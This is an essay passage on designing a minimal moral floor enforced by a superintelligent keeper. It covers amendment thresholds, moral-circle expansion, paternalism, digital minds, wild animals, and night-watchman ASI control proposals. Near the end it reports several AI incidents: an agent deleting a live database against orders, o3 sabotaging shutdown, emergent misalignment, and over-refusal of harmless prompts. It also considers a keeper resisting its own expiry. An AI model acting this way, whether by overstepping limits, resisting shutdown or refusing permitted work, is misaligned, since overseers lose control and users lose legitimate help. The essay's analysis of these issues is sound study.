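Designers usually set the same threshold for adding a rule and for repealing it. A high threshold slows the floor's growth but also makes any growth hard to reverse. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds, and a prohibition joins the floor when 70% of communities support it. Support later falls to 45%, so each community now has a 55% chance of voting for repeal. Repeal then succeeds about 1% of the time, and a prohibition that most communities no longer want will probably stay for generations.

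An asymmetric rule could require 67 votes to add a prohibition and only 51 to remove one. Repeal would then succeed about 82% of the time. The floor would still grow when opinion strongly favoured a new prohibition, but it could shrink again when opinion changed. But a repeal vote would sometimes succeed by luck when most communities still wanted the prohibition. With support for the prohibition at 55%, this would happen about 13% of the time, so the council might need to limit how often anyone could call a repeal vote.

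The greater danger is to the ban on torture itself. In ordinary times it would be safe even if a simple majority could repeal it. If each community had a 70% chance of voting to keep the ban, repeal would succeed about once in 110,000 votes. But after a terrorist attack, that chance could drop everywhere at once, and at 45% the next vote would probably repeal the ban. The people it protects are often unpopular at such moments, so it makes sense to entrench the original ban much more strongly and apply the asymmetric rule only to later additions. The founders would have to choose very carefully what to make permanent, since Congress tried in 1861 to give slavery the same kind of protection.

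California's Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, requires a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature to raise state taxes but lets a simple majority cut them. When legislators could not get two-thirds, they sometimes imposed fees instead, which needed only a simple majority. Voters responded in 2010 with Proposition 26, which reclassified many fees as taxes.

A keeper that could not get 67 votes for a ban on shunning might likewise decide that shunning was torture. To prevent this, any wider reading could count as an addition to the floor, and the keeper would have to use the old meaning until 67 communities accepted the new one. A court whose judges were independent of the keeper would have to decide which readings were wider. The communities would also need a way to overrule the judges, which Indian voters did not have in 2015.

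## Telling a wider moral circle from paternalistic overreach

Buxton defended both the abolition of slavery and the appointment of official protectors for Aboriginal people as ways to shield the abused. New South Wales later used the same language of protection when it took Aboriginal children from their parents. A superintelligent protector could likewise present any increase in its power as the next step after abolition. Refusing every increase would not solve the problem, because minimal protections limited to the people they covered in 1800 would have continued to exclude slaves.

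### Whether the circle really expands

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests people think count morally. In *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote that sympathy at first takes in only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with that passage. He argued that reason drives the expansion, because people can see by thinking that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a friend's.

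In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo argues that when people are unsure whether a being matters morally, they should take precautions based on the probability that it does. According to *Jeff Sebo*, the Prindle Institute's interview about the book, he thinks humanity should prepare to admit septillions more beings to the moral circle, including AI agents. A septillion is a one followed by 24 zeros.

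Lecky's sequence leaves out everyone who has lost moral standing. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, points out that ancient societies believed they owed a great deal to gods and ancestors, whom most modern people ignore. An atheist will answer that there was nobody to exclude. Gwern quotes a similar point from C. S. Lewis, that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them have learned a fact but made no moral advance. But some apparent widening also comes from a change in factual beliefs. If Saltmere's people discover that their computer programs feel pain, they can start protecting the programs without changing any moral belief.

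Judicial torture is a better example of a moral circle that has shrunk, because nobody doubts that the victims existed. Gwern writes that some northern European countries used little torture before Roman rule and a lot under it. They gave it up afterwards, brought it back when their governments revived Roman law, and later abandoned it again.

Individuals can narrow their circles too, and the circle doesn't reliably widen with age and reason. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of children aged roughly five to ten. In one American study, children tended to save two dogs over one person, while adults saved one person over even a hundred dogs. In another, younger children in Germany and the United States thought strangers had a duty to help a hurt child, but older ones thought only parents did. In Uganda, older children were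 more likely than younger ones to say that strangers must help. These are judgements about imaginary cases, however, and in other experiments children shared more stickers with strangers as they got older.

Danger may also shrink the moral circle. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that spreads and lasts only in favourable conditions. A successful protector would provide those conditions, so communities under it would probably want to include more and more beings in the circle. They might often be right, but growing support for inclusion would not prove it.

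### A test in three parts

A proposal to change a floor can alter:

- which beings the floor protects
- how bad a harm must be before the keeper may act
- whose judgement prevails when the keeper and the protected being disagree about what is good for it

A proposal that only widens the moral circle protects new members from the same harms as existing members and gives them as much say over their own lives. A proposal overreaches if it lowers the threshold for what counts as harm or overrides a competent person's choice. McGrath and Haslam's survey of students suggests that people can distinguish these kinds of change.

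Abolition mostly passes both tests. It gave enslaved people protections that free people already had, such as the right not to be sold, and let them decide where to live and whom to work for. The removal of Aboriginal children in New South Wales fails both, because the 1915 Act dropped the requirement to prove neglect and replaced the parents' judgement with the board's.

A single law can widen the moral circle and also override the judgement of the people it admits. Britain's Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed slaves but made most of those in the Caribbean work for their former owners as "apprentices", partly on the theory that they needed preparation for freedom. The test therefore works better when applied to each provision than to a law as a whole.

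Some changes that fail the test may still be worth making. Saltmere's wardens locked up a suspect for two years without a hearing, and banning that would lower the threshold below torture. The ban could be a good one, but its supporters should have to defend the lower threshold openly and win a vote on it, without relying on the prestige of abolition.

### Three bans for simulated minds

Suppose Saltmere runs two hundred simulated people on a machine beneath the chapel. They think and feel much as the islanders do, and the floor still bans only torture. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical for now, but a keeper in the far future could face this case early.

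An operator subjects one of the simulated people to what feels to her like hours of burning. The keeper interprets "anyone" in the ban as including her, so it stops him. It would have stopped him from doing the same to a prisoner, and she wants it to stop, so this only widens the moral circle. Saltmere can no longer do to simulated people what it was already barred from doing to humans.

Next the keeper bans boredom. The simulated people find it dull to check the harbour accounts all day, but so does the human clerk upstairs, and the keeper has never intervened for him. The ban is overreach whether it covers only simulated people, which gives them a lower threshold for intervention than everyone else, or covers everyone, which lowers the threshold across the island.

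Keeping the threshold fixed is harder than that example suggests. Someone running on a fast machine could be made to check accounts, without sleep or company, for what she experiences as ten thousand years in a single week. That could well be worse than a beating, and calling it boredom would not justify allowing it. But some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) warned that comparing welfare across kinds of minds may be incoherent or ill-defined. The surveyed experts also thought that digital minds with more than a thousand times a typical human's capacity for welfare were unlikely to appear soon after the first digital mind.

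If the threshold is an amount of suffering, a mind that feels everything a thousand times more strongly might cross it through mild boredom, and anyone who wanted the keeper to intervene on Saltmere could build such a mind. If the threshold is a list of treatments, the keeper will miss torments that no human body could undergo. The list is probably safer, provided the communities can vote to add torments such as the ten thousand years of accounts.

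Finally, some of the simulated people listen to the chapel's sermons and choose an ascetic life. They switch off their sense of taste, keep silent for months and accept some pain every spring. The keeper bans this. The ban is paternalism even if the pain meets the severity threshold, because it overrides a choice they seem competent to make. The same would be true of a ban on the human penitents' practices.

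The keeper may object that an operator could have written the wish for austerity into the simulated penitents. That is a reason to check whether they know of other ways to live, whether they can change their minds, and whether anyone punishes those who stop. But the keeper should apply the same standard to the human penitents, who did not choose their upbringing either. If a preference someone else designed can never be free, no simulated person can choose anything freely, and the keeper becomes the permanent guardian of them all.

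### Other signs of overreach

One obvious test is whether anyone inside the community asked for help. Mill required this before outsiders interfered with the Mormons, and both Saltmere's beaten thief and Julia Martinez met the requirement. But a prisoner in a cellar cannot ask, and people who do ask may want something other than protection. Akitoye invited the British into Lagos and gained the throne, and within ten years Britain owned the town. A request shows that somebody wants help, but not whether the victims want it or how much help they want.

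Another test, useful for exposing hypocrisy, is whether the protector lives under its own rule. Australia's federal government first imposed income management on Aboriginal communities, but not on white suburbs where child abuse also occurred. However, a rule with equal wording may still burden some groups more than others. The later version of income management, which applied regardless of race, still fell mostly on Indigenous people. Similarly, a superintelligent keeper could accept a ban on beer without any inconvenience. Equal treatment matters more for rules the keeper might be tempted to break. For example, it might simulate islanders in detail to predict what the real ones will do, and the ban on torturing simulated people should cover those simulations too.

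Mill's distinction between protecting people from others and protecting them from themselves rules out the ban on asceticism. It would have allowed much of the worst overreach in Australia, though, because officials said they were protecting children from their parents. It also allows the keeper to close the tavern to prevent beatings. The distinction is less clear when other people press someone to harm herself, as a widow's relatives might have done beside the pyre.

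Regret seems a promising test because a person who has had time to think can judge the interference herself. A drunk person pulled back from a cliff is usually grateful the next morning. But the protector can influence what people later feel. If a board takes a girl from her parents and teaches her to despise their way of life, she may thank the board for taking her, and a superintelligence could probably persuade almost anyone to be thankful. Protectors' own regret tends to come too late to help, as with Australia's national apology, which came 93 years after the 1915 Act.

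Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, also discuss the drunk at the cliff and a child who is afraid of an injection. They think interference is justified in these cases because it is temporary and leaves the person able to live freely afterwards. Outsiders can check this much sooner than they can check for regret. The keeper would meet this condition if it detained a penitent for an afternoon to make sure she understood the risks, then let her go. The Australian boards failed to meet it because they spent decades deciding where people lived and worked.

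### Beings that cannot consent

A newborn, a person with advanced dementia or a pig may have no considered judgement for a keeper to respect, so someone else has to decide for them. The nearest equivalent to respecting their choice is to leave the decision with whoever already cares for them until the harm reaches the threshold.

The rule works less well for pigs, because the farmer who looks after them also profits from killing them. The keeper therefore has to rely mostly on the threshold. If painful slaughter without stunning would count as torture when done to a human, the keeper has good reason to stop it. But it would need another argument to justify making the farmer give every pig a larger field.

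A keeper could also try to work out what such a being would want, either by considering what the animal would choose if it understood its situation or by watching what it seeks and avoids. These methods can give opposite answers, especially for wild animals.

### Wild animals as sovereign peoples

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka apply ideas about human citizenship to animals. They argue that all animals have a right not to be killed or harmed for human benefit, and that what else people owe them depends on how they live. Domesticated animals should be citizens of the societies humans brought them into and receive public health care. Animals such as city foxes, which live among people without depending on them, should have secure residency. Wild animals should be sovereign in their own territory.

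Donaldson and Kymlicka treat sovereignty as a tool to protect ways of life tied to a place against conquest, displacement and foreign rule. They do not claim that a lion and a gazelle form a nation in the ordinary sense. Animals that share a reef or a prairie need that protection even if they eat each other. People may help with a plague or rescue a single animal, but they may not abolish predation. Doing so would require separating species and controlling how they move, breed and socialise, which Donaldson and Kymlicka say would turn nature into a zoo.

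Oscar Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, replies that most wild animals live in something closer to a failed state. Most species produce many young and invest little in each. If a pair of fish produces two million eggs and the population stays level, only about two of the young survive to replace their parents. A population may survive this way for millennia, but Horta argues that only individuals matter morally, and nearly all of them fail to meet the challenges they face. Sovereignty cannot protect the autonomy of an animal that starves within days of hatching, because the animal never had any.

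He also doubts that an animal's resistance proves much. A trapped dog fights its rescuers because it is afraid, and would presumably accept help if it understood. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that a brief rescue differs greatly from lifelong management, and that captive wild animals still try to escape or attack their keepers after long periods of human care. They add that rates of violent crime are almost a hundred times higher in some countries than in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer, because Hondurans also have an interest in running their own lives.

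Most Hondurans survive childhood, which weakens the comparison with Honduras. Horta is right about how many young animals die, but he assumes they generally live long enough, and have developed enough, to suffer badly. Donaldson and Kymlicka have the better argument about animals such as elephants, which show persistent preferences about how they live. They concede that many short-lived animals have little chance of a flourishing life, but argue that rescuing them would destroy the freedom of the animals that do have that chance. The two sides differ less in practice than in theory, since Horta wants research and small projects before any large intervention.

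The three-part test does not settle this dispute. Both sides include wild animals in the moral circle, and being eaten alive is surely bad enough to meet any threshold. They disagree about whether the animals have a judgement that outsiders should respect. The answer may be yes for an elephant and no for a newly hatched fish, even if both live in the same river system.

A keeper could avoid the problem if its floor forbids acts rather than requiring it to prevent suffering. The rule "No community may torture anyone" can bind Saltmere's farmers but not a fox, because the farmers can understand the rule and choose to follow it. A keeper with a general duty to prevent torture-like suffering would have to deal with every fox and pike on the planet.

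Hooley (2022) takes a middle position in *Wild Animal Protectorates*. He thinks sovereignty fits animals badly and hides the duty of human states to stop their own citizens from harming them. He would treat wild animals as living in protectorates, modelled on human protected states. A keeper following this model would restrain Saltmere's hunters and developers more than its wildlife. Colonial protectorates are a warning, though, because protectors often found it easier to manage the protected than the people who threatened them.

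### More beings to watch

Protecting more kinds of beings increases surveillance even if the keeper never lowers its threshold for intervening. Pigs cannot report harm, so the keeper has to watch the barns. Protecting wild animals from one another would require it to monitor forests and seas.

Simulated people could complain if someone gave them a way to, but a cruel operator would not give them one. His neighbours may not report him either. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that people routinely leave AIs outside the moral circle, although they show some concern for AI welfare.

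The keeper would also have trouble telling which programs to protect. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* observes that it is easier to identify systems that seem to matter morally than systems that actually do. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that every established standard, such as sentience or consciousness, requires access to a being's inner states. The keeper would therefore have to look inside the programs, including ordinary ones if it wanted to find hidden victims.

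Suppose Saltmere's three thousand people each run a hundred programs, and thirty of those 300,000 programs contain a mind that can suffer. The keeper has a test that detects 99% of such minds and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would find about thirty minds and wrongly flag about three thousand programs, or a hundred for every mind found. Some of the wrongly flagged programs would be diaries or private letters. A superintelligence might have a much more accurate test, but the islanders would struggle to confirm that without an independent way to detect minds.

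Sebo's precautionary approach makes this harder. If the keeper must investigate any program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering, it may search computers on much weaker evidence than it would need to enter a house. The keeper could give a program the benefit of the doubt about whether it can suffer and still require ordinary evidence that someone is hurting it.

Saltmere could reduce the need for searches by registering machines powerful enough to run a mind and giving every simulated person a way to call the keeper. These measures would help the two hundred beneath the chapel, but not the pigs or a mind hidden on an unregistered machine.

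## Whether a superintelligent keeper's floor could be kept minimal

Only a keeper that watched every machine could be sure of finding a mind hidden on an unregistered one. Most designers of such keepers want to avoid that much surveillance, so they start with a short list of things the keeper must prevent. Even in written proposals, these lists tend to grow once the designers explain how the keeper would do its job.

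### What the proposals would have a keeper prevent

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a LessWrong post by an AI alignment researcher, takes its name from the minimal state that Nozick defended. It imagines the United States and China racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) after researchers have learned to align it, meaning to give it the aims its makers intend. The two countries could instead jointly build one to keep the peace. It would stop invasions, genocide and engineered plagues, but leave ordinary murders to the police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If the warning did not work, the ASI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

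The night watchman would also have to:

- observe the world closely enough to detect such threats
- prevent or audit the training of any AI that could rival it, while improving itself so that other AIs can safely become more capable
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure agreed in advance
- block premature claims to space, for example if Singapore tried to buy a large share of the reachable universe
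- prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody could later undo, such as a dictatorship enforced by AI
- prevent underhanded bargaining, such as extortion between countries

Watching for threats and blocking rival AIs follow fairly directly from keeping the peace, but refereeing negotiations does not. One commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage to change what the other side does. A keeper that policed such tactics would have a say in almost every treaty. The same keeper would do nothing for the thief in Saltmere's cell, because one beating is too small for it to act on.

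In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the research organisation Forethought considers a later period, when people are settling other stars. It argues that nobody could police such a civilisation from one capital, because news of a crime might take millions of years to arrive. Every probe that leaves the solar system would therefore carry its own superintelligent keeper. The keeper would enforce respect for property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Destroying the universe may be physically impossible, but some physicists' theories allow for vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light.

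Even this short code would require the keeper to have an overwhelming advantage over everyone in its colony. It would have to monitor industry, audit how people use computers and stop any probe that did not carry a copy of the keeper. It might also enforce contracts between star systems and collect taxes. The property rule also involves more than banning a single act, because the keeper cannot recognise theft until someone has decided who owns each star.

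The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who invented UniGov and wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people then hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to aligned AIs and keep the policy layer for themselves. A president still makes the daily decisions, but if someone stages a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles, the AI in charge of the missiles refuses.

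The scenario's rules for space are in an epilogue and a supplement. Alexander says the team worried that describing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. The rules ban slavery and torture, so they come closest to Saltmere's floor. But the supplement says an advanced superintelligence might need "non-trivial reflection" to find the precise bounds of these bans, including what counts as a negative experience and whether suffering is acceptable when a very good life depends on it.

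Online discussion of the scenario soon produced more rules. One defender of the two bans suggested that the settlement might also enforce exit rights and restrict permanent commitments by people who do not know what they are giving up. He also considered a rule against brainwashing but thought it would be harder to define. These are sensible ideas, and similar ones led Alexander from a simple right to leave to a compulsory class for every child.

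### Who interprets, amends and ends the rules

The night-watchman post compares unclear rules to unclear statutes, which courts interpret. Similarly, a group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI advisers could decide what the night watchman should do when its rules are unclear. The superintelligence could instead simulate a chosen panel and follow the agreement it predicts they would reach, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength.

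That last method would be dangerous for Saltmere, which has three thousand people and no army. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises a similar method in the scenario's agreement on AI training, in which a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decides which training practices are unsafe. It argues that real agreements are supposed to constrain how the parties use their strength. The objection is stronger for a protective floor, because the people who most need one usually have no clout.

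Under the post's proposal, amending the night watchman's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers of the day. The proposal doesn't name the United States and China, because they may not matter in a hundred years and should not keep a veto if they don't. But someone then has to decide which countries count as major powers, and could exclude a country that wants to retire the night watchman.

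A commenter raised a further problem with ending the arrangement. Today war is the last resort when countries fail to agree. A night watchman that bans war removes that option, so everyone will want to know what they would get if talks on a new settlement broke down. On Earth they could fall back on existing property rights, but nobody owns the stars. The founders might therefore have to settle the questions that the post would leave to wiser people later.

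Forethought would have keepers take instructions from "legitimate authorities". If everyone voted to add a prohibition, the keepers in every star system would adopt it, and they would all learn to watch for any newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought leaves open who votes and how. It acknowledges that a broad code that is hard to change could shut off moral progress, while people could evade a narrow code or rewrite one that is too easy to change.

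The keepers could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe leaves distant galaxies unable to affect one another. A disaster such as vacuum decay could then no longer spread between them. Forethought concedes that this separation would not prevent anyone from creating suffering within a galaxy.

*AI 2040* relies on AI to interpret its bans, and a critic asked why the delegates would use AI only for that. The critic argued that an AI wise enough to define torture could probably solve most other problems in moral philosophy soon afterwards, so the delegates might as well wait for those answers before signing a treaty about the cosmos. A co-author of the scenario replied that using AIs this way was basically the right move. He also agreed that AIs may not become good at philosophy by default, and that making them so may be very difficult.

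Whether the floor stays small depends as much on when the AI defines its terms as on how wise the AI is. If Saltmere accepts a ban on torture and a superintelligence works out afterwards what counts as torture, the islanders have agreed to a ban whose scope someone else will set. It would be safer for the AI to work out the definition first and for the communities to vote on it before it binds them.

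### Which causes of growth would remain

Many human protectors gained when their mandates grew. Leopold got rubber and ivory, Australian boards got control of wages, and inspectors kept their jobs. An aligned keeper need not want any of this, but its designers could accidentally give it a financial interest. The night-watchman post suggests letting the keeper earn the resources for its own improvement in the world economy, and Forethought's keeper might be funded by taxes. A keeper that had to pay for its computers would have a reason to care about Saltmere's harbour fees, much as British officials cared about palm oil in Lagos. The people around the keeper could also be selfish. If people on a neighbouring island wanted Saltmere's fishing grounds, they might report every harsh word on Saltmere as torture.

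The floor could also rise without anyone being greedy. However intelligent the keeper is, some acts will be borderline cases of "torture", and a keeper that can foresee more causes of a beating will find more opportunities to prevent one. People will go on creating new kinds of minds, some of which will deserve protection. The students began calling purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and nobody knows whether a keeper would similarly begin calling milder acts cruel as cruelty became rare.

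Cheap monitoring would be a new reason for the keeper's mandate to grow. Inspectors cost money, so governments have to decide which abuses are worth looking for. The East India Company, for example, could not have placed an official in every house in Bengal. Once a keeper has sensors in a thousand houses, adding another costs almost nothing, so nobody has to justify it on budget grounds by asking whether it is necessary.

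One commenter on the night-watchman post thought AI could make wide searches less intrusive. Police who search a house remember everything they see, but an AI inspector that looked only for self-replicating weapons could have everything except its official report wiped from its memory. Another commenter replied that people would have good reason to distrust such an inspector, and that others would be tempted to use the precedent for different purposes. The reply is persuasive, because wiping the inspector's memory would protect what it had already seen but would not stop anyone from later giving it more things to look for.

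British officials in India had to worry about another revolt, but the night watchman would prevent any other AI from becoming strong enough to resist it. One critic called this "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred several keepers with separate jurisdictions, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Competition would restrain the keepers somewhat, but it would not help people who cannot leave, and two keepers might claim the same place. The post itself describes a hypothetical dispute over Taiwan between an American and a Chinese night watchman.

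A keeper's rules could also last far longer than any human law. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors think differently. An AI institution could store exact copies of itself in many places, correct errors in them and use old copies to check whether the values of newer ones had changed. This would help keep a good floor minimal, but it would also preserve a bad one.

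Even very rare mistakes add up over such periods. Suppose a keeper considers one borderline case each century, and each time has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently adopting a wider reading. Over a million years, the chance that its floor grows is about 1%. Over a hundred million years it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If a billion star systems each had a keeper like this and their mistakes were independent, about a thousand floors would grow every century.

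Identical keepers would not make independent mistakes, so they might all read a case correctly or all get it wrong. Forethought discusses the same difficulty with software bugs. If every keeper has the same design, one flaw puts every colony at risk, but adding designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Variety seems better for limiting the growth of a mandate, because colonies with narrow floors could at least show that reading the mandate more widely was unnecessary. The choice is much harder for vacuum decay, because a single failure could end everything.

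### The safeguards under a superintelligent keeper

Bans on named acts seldom grew much in federal constitutions, but under a superintelligence they could grow if they don't specify how early the keeper may step in. A keeper that foresees tomorrow's beating could arrest the warden tonight or close the tavern this afternoon, and call either one enforcing the ban on torture. The founders could fix this by stating when the keeper may act on each item. It would have to act early against an attempt to destroy the universe, since there would be no second chance, but it could wait to stop a beating until the warden raised his hand. Human police sometimes need to act on predictions because they would otherwise arrive too late, but a keeper fast enough to catch the warden's arm has much less need to do so.

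An expiry date for the keeper itself could be dangerous. If the night watchman had spent fifty years preventing rivals from emerging and everyone knew when it would switch off, the strongest countries would spend its last years preparing to replace it. It may be better for only the keeper's initial terms to expire, as they did at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recounts that Intelsat began under interim agreements, that talks on permanent ones started after five years, and that these came into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in accepting them.

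Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A keeper's founders could set a date for renegotiating its mandate while keeping the ban on torture in force until a successor took over. Prohibitions the communities added later could expire unless the communities voted to renew them. If a ban on shunning lapsed by mistake, the islanders could probably survive a few unpleasant months while the council restored it.

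Entrenchment has a different problem, which is that a keeper could enforce a drafting mistake long after everyone had forgotten why the drafters made it. By contrast, national constitutions seldom last long, so even a supposedly permanent clause usually disappears with the state that adopted it. Distance makes the problem worse, because settlers who have gone far enough could never receive a repeal. Forethought notes that the expansion of the universe will prevent messages from the centre from ever reaching them.

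The founders should therefore entrench as little as possible until they have seen the rules work. Avi Parrack, whose comments on space governance Forethought praises, suggests "softly" locking in definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that people can amend later. A reader of the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed that, instead of everyone getting a share of the universe at once, people could increase their resources tenfold, see what goes wrong, and then do it again. That would leave about seven more steps before anyone had their full share of the sun's output. By the time probes left for other stars, the founders would know much more about which rules people tend to stretch.

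A two-thirds rule can stop the floor from growing only if the group of voters is fairly stable. In a world of simulated people, anyone with enough computers could create new communities and fill them with copies of their supporters. Suppose 45 of 100 communities want to ban shunning, which is well short of two-thirds. If they create 65 new communities that agree, they have 110 votes out of 165, which is enough. The 55 original opponents then have to obey the ban, though none of them has changed its position. Treating copies of the same person as one voter would help, as would making new communities wait perhaps fifty years before they vote on the floor. The wait would be unfair to some genuine newcomers, who would have to live under rules they had no part in making, so the floor's existing protections should cover them from the start.

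Giving interpretation to a separate court works only if the court is independent of the keeper. A panel simulated by the keeper would not be independent, even if the simulation were accurate, because the keeper would choose the questions and the evidence. A human panel could have the same problem if everything it knew about Saltmere came from the keeper's sensors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's idea of stored minds offers a partial remedy. The communities could store an interpreter approved at the founding, run it on machines the keeper does not control, and start a fresh copy for each case. Such a judge would not have spent two centuries looking at milder and milder cruelty. It would also know nothing learned since the founding, so the communities would need the power to replace it. If the court could not decide whether an act was torture, the keeper would have to refrain from intervening.

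A limited remedy, like the federal courts' power to release a tribe's prisoners, seems harder to impose on a keeper that could do anything it liked, because the rule would restrain the keeper only if it chose to obey. The night-watchman post suggests dividing the work among several systems, so that one decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the mandate and a third carries it out. On Saltmere, the system that ran the sensors might be unable to move anything, while the one that controlled the cell doors could only open them. The two could still conspire, particularly if they came from the same developer, but even together they could not shut a door. The veto in *AI 2040* is similarly narrow, since an AI that can only refuse to launch a missile cannot use the missile to enforce its views on other matters, such as marriage.

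### When the floor is too narrow

A keeper held to such limits might allow terrible things. The clearest example comes from an online argument about the ELYSIUM proposal, which would give each person a private utopia and an Advocate, an AI that represents that person's interests. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, banning unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and the use of utopias as weapons.

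A critic of the proposal assumed perfect enforcement of every rule, then looked for a way around the rules. In his example, Bob does not want to hurt anybody, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The rules forbid Bob's Advocate from torturing any mind it creates and require each new mind to consent enthusiastically to being created. So the Advocate designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, although nobody does anything to him. The Advocate makes many slightly different copies of him and keeps them alive for a very long time.

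Steve would regard OldSteve as a version of himself and would be horrified, but he would never find out, because a test for torture in Bob's utopia would find none. The victims are in the moral circle and suffer severely, yet the keeper of a floor that bans only torture would have no power to help them.

A defender of ELYSIUM suggested several ways to close the gap:

- A "cosmic block" could prevent Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. The critic replied that this would mean erasing a large part of people's memories, and that the rules would still not protect OldSteve.
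- Anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it used, with both sides' resources then destroyed. The critic pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine others. If everyone started with equal shares, the ten could spend nine shares to destroy their victims' nine and live on the one that remained.
- The rules could require informed consent and also test how much of a being's existence was miserable. The defender acknowledged that he had no fully satisfactory answer.

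The AIs enforcing the rules could be made as clever as the Advocates trying to evade them. This would help with poor enforcement, but OldSteve's maker has not broken a rule. Even brilliant enforcers cannot punish an act that the rules permit unless they treat the rules as broader than they are, and doing so expands their mandate.

Testing for misery would probably help OldSteve the most, but it would turn the ban on torture into a general power to inspect people's minds. A narrower option is to ban creating a mind that its maker can foresee will spend most of its life in agony. The keeper could enforce this by examining the design and the maker's records. The ban would cover Bob's Advocate without giving the keeper authority over a Saltmere penitent or an ordinary unhappy child. Communities could also let an independent court issue a temporary ban when someone invents a torment the list omits,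 provided that the ban ends after a year unless two-thirds of the communities adopt it.

The critic argued that no list would be enough, because even if people patch every loophole they can find, a superintelligence that wants to hurt Steve will find another. In his view, the only reliable protection is to avoid creating such an AI, by giving Steve some influence over which preferences about him other people's AIs adopt.

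This is a strong objection to any scheme that gives every citizen a superintelligent Advocate. It is weaker where most people do not have one, because Saltmere's wardens are not clever enough to need such an elaborate defence. But following the critic's advice would also enlarge the keeper's job, because the keeper would have to examine the aims of every AI, including assistants that had never harmed anyone, to make sure that none had adopted cruel ones. Some of that power may be necessary in a world full of superintelligences, in which case the communities should grant it openly, as a rule about building AIs, and not let the keeper derive it from the ban on torture.

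### Whether anyone could guarantee a narrow remit

Forethought supports the plan only conditionally, and "would probably oppose" it without strong guarantees that the keeper would enforce only the narrow code. It argues that no present government should have a keeper's surveillance powers, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

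The night-watchman post describes how the major powers might obtain some assurance. They would first agree on a written description of the keeper's duties, then monitor its training closely enough to confirm that the developers had used the agreed text and hidden no backdoor. According to the post, complete trust may be too much to expect, but the powers might get about halfway there.

Both plans deal better with hidden betrayal than with honest drift. A mathematical proof can show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification captures what people meant. A proof is useful for a rule as precise as "No probe may leave without a copy of this program", but "No one may create astronomical suffering" would first need a definition of suffering that a program can apply. *AI 2040* expects even the much older idea of torture to need further work by a superintelligence. So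 the strongest guarantees may be available for the rules about probes and weapons, while the rules against cruelty would still depend on judgement.

Recent AI systems have not always stayed within their instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no changes without his permission. That year, the research group Palisade tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would let a computer shut it down in the middle of a task. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had explicitly instructed it to allow the shutdown.

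The shutdown result is the most relevant to a keeper that is supposed to retire. o3 probably treated the shutdown as another obstacle because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. A keeper with the task of ending torture might treat its own expiry date the same way. But o3 prevented the shutdown in only a small share of the runs where it was explicitly told to allow it, compared with 79 of 100 runs without that instruction. Clear limits evidently helped a great deal, though not enough for a machine that no one could overrule.

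Other experiments cast doubt on whether a narrow job produces a narrow character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, none of which involved politics or ethics. But on a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A commenter on the night-watchman post concluded that even a well-trained keeper would probably have many values besides keeping the peace, and that countries could not assume it was politically neutral.

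AI models can also apply a prohibition too widely. Some have refused to explain how to "kill" a computer program, a routine technical task, because the word sounds violent. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues tested models on about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but are not. Models that were better at refusing dangerous requests generally refused more harmless ones too. This looks a little like concept creep, since a rule against assisting violence spreads to cases that only resemble it. Developers face a choice similar to that of a keeper's founders, because they can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other.

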